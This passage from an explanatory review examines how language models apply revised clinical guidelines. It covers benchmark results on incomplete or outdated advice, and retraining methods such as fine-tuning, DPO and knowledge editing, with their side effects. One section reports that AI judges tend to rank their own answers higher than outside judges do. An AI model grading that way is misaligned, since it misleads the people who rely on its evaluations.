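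It would be a mistake to conclude from this that larger models are no better at applying a revision. The gap is a difference between two rates, so if recognition and completeness both rise by five points, it stays the same even though more patients get complete advice. A model that missed most revisions would even have a small gap. The share of recognised revisions that a model also applied in full is more informative. It was 58.5 / 90.8 = 64% for Qwen3-4B and 77.9 / 98.0 = 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol, if every complete answer also counted as recognising the change. (These two models differ in much more than size, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone.)

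Completeness is also a demanding standard because one missing part is enough to fail. Suppose a revision has five important parts and a model includes each of them with an independent probability of 90%. It will include all five in only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of its answers. With a probability of 95%, the figure is 77%. The number of parts is invented, but scores like those of Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with models that get most of each revision right.

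ChronoEvo's models had the new text in front of them throughout, so poor recall can't explain the gap. It might for the models that Tan and colleagues asked for advice without showing them the new text.

### How much old advice stays behind

Most of Qwen3-4B's incomplete answers did not rely on outdated advice. Its answers were incomplete for 41.5% of the revisions, but GPT-5 found wrongly retained old advice for only 5.9% of the revisions, or about 100 answers. For 4.5%, the answer combined incompatible old and new advice. Even if these two groups did not overlap, they would make up only a quarter of the incomplete answers. Of all Qwen3-4B's answers, 19.8% were clinically wrong, so at least 9.4% were wrong without retaining old advice or mixing it with new advice.

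That can happen when the model drops a condition, as in the second rectal cancer answer. Earlier models also tended to drop conditions when they summarised research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with human-written summaries of the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

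Old advice survived more often when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, the eligible population or a procedure than when it added new advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the similarity of the old and new wording, the years between editions and the length of the texts, and corrected for testing many types of revision. This makes sense because a panel that moves from "offer" to "consider" leaves nearly everything else in the sentence as it was, and a model can easily copy the old verb along with the rest. But additions are an easy standard of comparison, because there is little for the model to retain when the old edition had no advice on a point.

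The 12 types of revision did not differ significantly in how often answers were complete or in their overall mix of errors. Replacements had an especially large gap between recognition and completeness, but there were only 73 of them. At a completeness rate of 58.5%, the margin of error for a group that size is about 11 points either way, even before accounting for several revisions coming from the same guideline. The evidence therefore supports taking extra care with old wording when a recommendation's strength or population changes, but it does not support ranking the types by difficulty.

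It is also unclear whether the models copied the old advice from the prompt or learned it in training, because the full-evidence prompt contained the old recommendation. Giving the models only the new passage would have separated these explanations. Two of the same researchers have shown that an earlier judgement in the input can move a model's answer towards it. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models records of intensive-care patients together with a previous estimate of risk. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90%, with the patient's current evidence unchanged, raised the models' own estimates by 26.2 percentage points.

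### Telling the model to put the new evidence first

Perhaps the model detected the change but gave the new passage too little weight. To test this, Zeng and colleagues rewrote only the instructions, telling Qwen3-4B explicitly that the updated evidence had priority over the old recommendation.

| Qwen3-4B | Standard instructions | New evidence first | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
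|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 90.8% | 91.7% | +0.9 (−0.4 to +2.3) |
| Correct | 80.2% | 82.6% | +2.4 (+0.7 to +4.0) |
| Complete | 58.5% | 59.3% | +0.8 (−1.1 to +2.7) |
| Retained old advice | 5.9% | 4.3% | −1.6 (−2.6 to −0.6) |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.9) |

The instruction is worth using because it is easy to add, removed more than a quarter of the retained old advice and made about 40 more answers correct. The changes in recognition and completeness were not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out a gain in completeness of more than about three points.

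However, the researchers asked the model to prioritise the passage, not to include everything in it. Their standard instructions even discouraged completeness by asking for a direct and concise recommendation. They also limited Qwen3-4B to 256 new tokens and switched off its reasoning mode. A doctor given the same instructions might also leave out a follow-up interval. A next test could ask the model to include every condition, dose and exception in the passage. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar on consultations between doctors and specialists. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the answers of general-purpose models but worsened those of specialised clinical search tools, perhaps because the tools already had carefully written instructions.

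### One model as author, checker and judge

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and judged the answers. If it misread a guideline, it could repeat the error at each stage and mark a correct answer wrong. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge all of Qwen3-4B's answers again, and the gap remained, but both judges come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

A judge may also favour certain models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank the answers. Models tended to rank their own answers higher than outside judges did, with or without a grading scheme, and the paper recommends panels of judges from different model families. GPT-5 wasn't among the 14 models in the ChronoEvo comparison, but the three top-tier candidates were its successors and might have benefited from a style similar to its own. However, OpenAI's models also did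 best in Wu and colleagues' tests when Claude and Gemini models did the grading. Favouritism would affect the models' ranking more than the existence of the gap, which Qwen3-4B also shows.

Incomplete passages may have caused part of the gap. GPT-5 wrote each reference recommendation from the new guideline and later verified it against the guideline's text, but the tested models saw only the supporting passage. If the reference recommendation included a dose that the passage didn't mention, a model could have left it out even if it used everything in the passage. Checking by hand whether each passage contains everything in its reference recommendation would show how often this happened.

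The test was also easier than real use because the models got a short passage on exactly the right point. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini models either condensed excerpts from BMJ Best Practice or the full article on a condition, and the models consistently did worse with the full article. They also found that web search raised agreement with newly updated advice by 4.6 points on average, but that models still did far better when given the right guidance directly.

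### What two clinicians found

In the best check on GPT-5's judgements, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon rated 300 answers without knowing GPT-5's verdicts or each other's. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached a joint verdict.

| 300 answers | Clinicians | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| Complete | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| Gap | 40.3 points | 34.0 points |

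GPT-5 rated completeness more leniently than the clinicians did. They disagreed on 44 answers, and the totals imply that GPT-5 passed 30 that the clinicians considered incomplete and failed 14 that they considered complete. So the clinicians' ratings give no reason to think that GPT-5 exaggerated the gap. Deciding whether an answer includes "every clinically important part" takes judgement, and the two surgeons disagreed about completeness on 12% of the answers before their discussion. Most of the guidelines were probably also outside their specialties.

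The sample was harder than the full benchmark. The researchers drew 250 answers from their main analysis and added 50 on selected types of change, 20 of them replacements. The added answers can't account for the whole result. The clinicians judged 144 answers incomplete, so even if that included all 50 added answers, 94 of the other 250 (38%) were also incomplete. But the exact percentages apply only to this sample, not to all guideline changes or to stronger models.

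Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were correct in what they included. The clinicians also rated one answer as complete but wrong.

### Wrong advice and missing detail

The table uses these figures to divide up the gap, on the assumption that answers that missed the change were wrong and, for the two models, that complete answers were correct.

| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Clinicians' sample |
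|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58.5% | 77.9% | 52.0% |
| Correct but incomplete | 21.7% | 13.7% | 27.7% |
| Recognised the change, but incomplete and wrong | 10.6% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Missed the change | 9.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

The two middle rows make up the gap. In all three columns, about a third of the gap is wrong advice and the rest is correct but incomplete. The wrong answers matter more because they contain the new guideline's main idea and so look current. A doctor who checked only whether the model knew about the revision would have accepted them.

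A "clinically wrong" answer wouldn't necessarily harm a patient. Presenting a weak recommendation as a strong one contradicts the guideline, but for many patients the treatment would be the same. But a missing detail can be serious. In Wu and colleagues' study, specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm could result from taking or omitting them. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors, which occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

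That 80% doesn't apply to ChronoEvo's correct but incomplete answers. Wu and colleagues counted an omission as severe only if all three specialists who rated the action judged that leaving it out would be severely harmful, whereas ChronoEvo's category includes any omission that didn't make the answer clinically wrong. Their automatic grader was also strict, often treating an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 8.4% of answers that conflicted with the new guideline are therefore a better first estimate of the risk than the 22.1% that were incomplete. The true figure could be lower if many of the conflicts were harmless, or higher if some of the missing details were vital.

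Grading errors by their consequences would help separate serious omissions from minor ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues did this by rating each treatment plan as acceptable or as a minor, moderate or major deviation from the guidance. On that scale, omitting the reason for offering monitoring after rectal cancer treatment would presumably be a minor deviation, while omitting the condition that the tumour must be gone would be a major one. ChronoEvo's completeness measure counts both as the same failure.

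Incomplete answers can still help a doctor who would otherwise have forgotten more. When nine primary care physicians in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study saw AI recommendations, the share of their plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mostly because they left out less. But those doctors knew enough to add what the AI had missed. A patient who asks a chatbot alone sees only the answer, which doesn't show that a condition or a dose is missing.

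## Retraining models on new guidelines

Supplying a guideline with every question works only if the system finds the right edition, and even then the model may leave out a condition or a dose. A developer can instead retrain the model to give the new advice without a document. For this to help patients, the model has to apply the advice to cases that don't mention the guideline and still answer other medical questions as well as before. In several experiments, models learned the new recommendations but failed to meet one of these requirements.

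### Four ways to change what a model has learned

The most thorough method is continued training, in which the developer resumes next-word training on newer text. This exposes the model to new recommendations in many wordings, along with other recent writing. Huang and colleagues note that continued training takes a lot of computing power. Newer text may also still repeat old advice.

Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples than pretraining, usually questions with good answers, and raises the probability of each word in those answers. To save computing power, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 contains about 6.6 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 trains two thin matrices with a total of 2 × 8 × 2,560 ≈ 41,000 numbers and adds their product to the original matrix.

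Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer, while preference training also uses a wrong answer to avoid. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each example consists of a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For a guideline update, these could be the current and the old advice. Training reduces

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] ),

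where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, β sets how much a change counts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the expression equals −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the current advice and halves that of the old. The difference is then log 2 − log ½ = log 4, σ is 0.8, and the expression falls to 0.22.

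The expression depends only on how much the probability of the current advice changes relative to that of the old advice, so it would also be 0.22 if the current advice became half as likely and the old advice an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid the old advice without making it any more likely to give the current advice.

Knowledge editing targets a particular fact. One common approach treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns an internal pattern k, such as the one for "hepatitis B treatment threshold", into an output. To make the pattern k* produce a new output v*, an editor can use

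W′ = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*).

The new matrix produces exactly v* for k*. For any other pattern k, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by (k · k*) / (k* · k*). A pattern with no overlap with k* keeps its old output, while one with a 30% overlap gets 30% of the correction. Many medical facts are closely related, such as a drug's doses for adults and for children, so an edit to one could easily distort another.

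Each edit is quick, but a guideline revision usually requires several. *MedREK* (2025) points out that revised guidelines often affect many related facts at once, while medical editing methods mostly handle one at a time. An edit also has to carry over to questions other than the one used to make it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that edits to medical knowledge generalised better when the target included an explanation generated by the model instead of only the answer.

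### What new facts can do to old ones

Fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge of facts that are still correct. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on 16,000 questions about general facts, such as the capitals of states. The model already knew half of the answers. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the answers it hadn't known. The drop did not occur when the researchers trained the model only on familiar facts, so the new facts must have caused it, rather than fine-tuning in general.

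The damage to the model's existing knowledge depended on how much the new facts resembled the old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This is a concern for guideline updates, which involve drugs and diseases that already appear throughout the training data. But the new facts didn't contradict any old ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a revision would do.

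Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about two points with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. Freezing everything except the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, so that method is no use for updating guidelines.

### DriftMedQA: current advice and invented old advice

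In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared preference training with retrieval. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory version of each to represent outdated advice.

| Kind of change | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the recommendation | 53 | "May consider" and "should recommend" |
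| Treatment | 46 | Metformin and GLP-1 receptor agonists |
| Diagnostic threshold | 42 | Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) of at least 6.5% and at least 7.0% |
| Way of delivering care | 32 | Lifelong monitoring and short-term surveillance |
| Patients covered | 22 | Adults under 60 and adults under 70 |

Qwen2.5-72B then turned each of the 390 pieces of advice into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the other ten added a detail that might sway a decision, such as a patient's self-diagnosis or lack of money. This produced 4,290 scenarios, half with current advice and half with the invented version. The model being tested had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

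The researchers used three main measures:

- the endorsement rate, which is the share of scenarios with current advice that the model endorses;
- the rejection rate, which is the share of scenarios with "outdated" advice that it rejects;
- the conflict ratio, which is the number of pairs in which it endorses both versions, divided by the number in which it endorses at least one.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated versions. The average of these two rates was 65%, the highest of the seven models, but a model that endorsed everything would score 50%.

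Ministral-8B mostly answered no. It had the highest rejection rate (0.80) and the lowest conflict ratio (0.34), seemingly the opposite of GPT-4o, but it can have endorsed no more than about 40% of the current advice. Three models had better averages of the endorsement and rejection rates, the lowest of them 0.60, which limits Ministral-8B's endorsement rate to about 2 × 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.40. A low conflict ratio is therefore a good sign only if the endorsement rate is high.

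### Retrieval, preference training and both

For retrieval, Wu, Xu and colleagues stored the 195 current recommendations and gave the model the two that best matched each scenario. These included the right one 92% of the time. For preference training, they applied DPO with LoRA to three small models until each chose the current version in all 195 pairs. This took two high-end graphics processors, which is modest compared with what continued training requires.

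| Llama-3-8B | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.45 |
| Retrieval | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.43 |
| Retrieval and DPO | 0.26 |

Retrieval increased the conflicts even though the store contained only correct advice. When a scenario proposed the outdated version, the system returned a current recommendation with mostly the same words, and a small model could have mistaken the resemblance for support. Conflicts may also have increased partly because retrieval made models endorse more current advice, so a pair in which Llama-3-8B had endorsed only the outdated version could become a conflict. But Llama-3-8B's rejection rate also fell, so this doesn't explain the whole increase.

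The result for DPO alone was more discouraging. Llama-3-8B learned to pick the current version of every recommendation when shown both, but its conflict ratio hardly changed in patient scenarios, where only one version appeared.

Combining DPO with retrieval worked best for all three models and reduced Ministral-8B's conflict ratio from 0.34 to 0.10. It also produced the best average of endorsement and rejection, so the models had not simply learned to say no. The researchers suggest that DPO may have made the models better at using the retrieved text.

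### What invented advice can and can't test

The researchers invented the outdated versions, so a model that endorsed one may have been accepting a threshold or drug that no guideline ever recommended, rather than repeating old knowledge. GPT-4o's rejection rate therefore measures how often it rejects plausible wrong advice. Real old advice could be harder to reject, since models have often learned it from many documents.

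Some pairs are also less contradictory than they look. In the largest group, only the strength of the recommendation changes. If the question is whether a doctor may offer a drug, the answer can be yes under both "may consider" and "should recommend". A 50-year-old qualifies whether the age limit is 60 or 70. In such cases, a model could reasonably endorse both versions.

DPO and retrieval both used the same 195 recommendations as the test. The scenarios were new, so the experiment fairly tests whether a model can apply advice it has just learned. But it doesn't show how the training affects the rest of the model's medical knowledge, or whether the retrieval system can find the right edition of a guideline, since it wasn't tested on choosing between editions. A hospital would need to know both before relying on DPO and retrieval together.

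### The same cancer updates as four kinds of question

Huang and colleagues tested whether the form of the training questions matters. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had rejected some NCCN recommendations and given other advice instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned those recommendations and that advice into four sets of 2,530 training items. The examples below are invented and use the new lung cancer staging rules.

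| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Short answer | A patient has a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side. What is the stage, and why? |
| Multiple select | The same patient, with a list of statements about stage and treatment. Choose all that are correct. |
| Fill in the blank | The same patient. "The stage is therefore ____." |
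| Matching | Two patients, one with spread to a single group of nodes and one with spread to several. Match each to a stage from a shared list. |

In the matching example, the first patient is at stage IIIA under both the old and new rules, while the second moves from IIIA to IIIB. The model has to learn which patients the revision affects, so this format might also reduce over-updating.

The researchers compared fine-tuning on each format with two retrieval methods and two editing methods. On their 1,992 staging cases, the model gets credit for its reasoning only if it also gets the stage right. HealthBench Professional measures general medical ability using clinicians' real conversations with a chatbot.

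| Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning, multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuning, fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Simple retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
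| CARE (retrieval) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE (editing) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Matching questions did best on every measure. They contained an average of 2.7 patients each, so the model trained on more decisions, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason for their advantage. When the researchers gave the other formats as many patients, which took about 2.7 times as much training, those formats still reached only 62% to 63%. Matching questions that grouped unrelated cases scored 62.5%, which suggests that the advantage comes from comparing similar patients.

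Both editing methods sharply lowered the model's general medical score. RECIPE adds a short learned prefix to relevant questions. With it, the model got nearly as many stages right as with matching, but it gave correct reasoning less often than the original model, and its general score fell by 60%. AlphaEdit changes weights in five of the model's 36 layers and is designed to preserve other knowledge. It barely improved staging and lowered the general score by almost two-thirds. Retrieval also lowered that score, but a developer can switch retrieval off for questions that don't need it.

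### How far to trust the staging result

All eight authors work for Xunfei Healthcare Technology, a Chinese company that builds medical models. The company would benefit commercially from a cheap way to bring a small model's performance close to that of much larger ones. It has released the test, code and prompts, so others can check the result.

The paper's second experiment looks wrong. The researchers report repeating the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but all nine of its staging scores are exactly 0.4 points higher than Qwen3-4B's, as are all nine of its scores for stage and reasoning together. On a set of liver cancer questions, all nine are exactly 4.0 points higher. Two different models would almost never produce such constant gaps. The Llama results also conflict with the paper's table of significance tests. The table lists matching's lead over multiple select as 2.8 points, but the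 scores give 3.1. An error in preparing the table could explain this. Until the researchers clear it up, the Llama figures can't confirm the Qwen results, which need an independent repeat.

Even if the Qwen figures are right, nearly all of the rise from 57.6% to 64.8% came from patients whose stage is the same under the old and new rules. The researchers sorted the cases by how the staging rules had changed, and going back to an earlier rule would change the stage in only 2.5% of them, or about 50. The original model staged 56% of these correctly (28 cases) and the updated model 62% (31 cases), so they account for only 3 of the roughly 143 additional correct answers. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the model's staging in general, with little of the gain coming from replacing outdated knowledge.

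### When the answer key is out of date

Old tests make it harder to tell whether an update has worked. The lung cancer questions with the outdated answer key come from MedGUIDE, which is based on 2024 NCCN guidelines and also covers liver cancer. Huang and colleagues had experts compare its answer key with the latest guidelines.

| | Liver cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer is still current | 92.2% | 43.8% |
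| Qwen3-4B, original | 63.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after matching questions | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 85.1% |

A model that followed today's lung cancer guideline perfectly would score about 44%, while one that had memorised the 2024 edition would score 100%, so choosing a model by this score would favour the most outdated one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%. At most 43.8 points of that can come from answers that are still current, so on at least 41% of the questions it gave an answer that the latest guideline no longer supports.

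The updated Qwen3-4B scored 23.2% on lung cancer, lower than dropping outdated answers alone would explain. If it had answered every still-current question correctly, it would have scored at least 43.8%, so it must have missed nearly half of those questions. Some of the ten-point loss may therefore come from forgetting advice that was still valid, or from missing questions it had previously guessed correctly.

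Correcting the answer key would solve part of the problem. Reporting changed and unchanged questions separately would solve the rest, because a falling score under the old key is a good sign only on the changed questions.

### Commercial fine-tuning services

A hospital that uses a company's model usually can't change the weights itself, but it can upload training examples if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested such services on five models, all now old, in *FineTuneBench*. They collected 125 real changes in medical practice from reference sources for doctors and wrote a direct question and a short patient case for each. They trained each model on 50 direct questions that it had answered with outdated or otherwise wrong advice, then tested it on the matching cases.

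| Model | Direct questions (used in training) | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

One change raised the age for routine RSV vaccination in healthy adults from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it. But when the patient was a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. Llama-3-8B had a similar problem after DPO, in a case where the old advice was real.

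These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best result from several lengths of training. With 50 cases, each score also has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the gap between learning the answer and using it is too large to be due to chance.

Fine-tuning on news questions also made the models overconfident. After learning the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024, a model gave the same temperature for that date in 2030. It should have declined to answer, since nobody could know. Similarly, a model that has memorised a dose from this year's guideline might give the same dose just as confidently when asked about a future edition.

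*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025), a later study of more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5 models, helps explain the weak results. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its cutoff, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly. Questions and answers worked much better than articles as training material, so a hospital would do better to train a model on these than on the guideline's text. Numbers were harder to teach than categories, and models did poorly at using new facts in reasoning with several steps. Both weaknesses would affect treatment thresholds, which are numbers and take several steps to apply to a patient.

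OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training after 6 January 2027. According to the software company Tessl, businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon after OpenAI announced the closure.

### Why retrained models go out of date again

Retraining gives a model a later cutoff, but the weights stop changing when it ends. According to Huang and colleagues, the NCCN revises its lung cancer guideline four to six times a year. A model kept current by fine-tuning would need it every two or three months, with tests for lost knowledge each time. If each round did a little damage, the losses could add up. Chen and colleagues therefore test how repeated edits affect a model's other medical knowledge and general ability.

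A fine-tuned model also stops working when its base model is shut down. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A hospital can keep its training questions, but it has to repeat the training on another model and check the results again.

Preference training can teach a model to avoid an answer that becomes correct again when an authority's guideline change is reversed. Suppose a developer had used DPO in February 2026 to teach a model that the CDC no longer recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The rejected answer would have been that the CDC did recommend it. That answer became correct again in March, when a court suspended the new schedule, but the model would have been trained against it. With retrieval, the developer could have replaced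 one document instead of retraining the model.

Training may be more useful for teaching a model how to handle documents, because that skill stays useful when guidelines change. The combined result in DriftMedQA is only weak evidence for this, because the models had already memorised the recommendations they retrieved. A better experiment would use DPO on half of the recommendations and test the model, with retrieval, on the other half. If it still rejected outdated advice more often than a model without DPO that was given the same documents, it would have learned to use guidelines it wasn't trained on.
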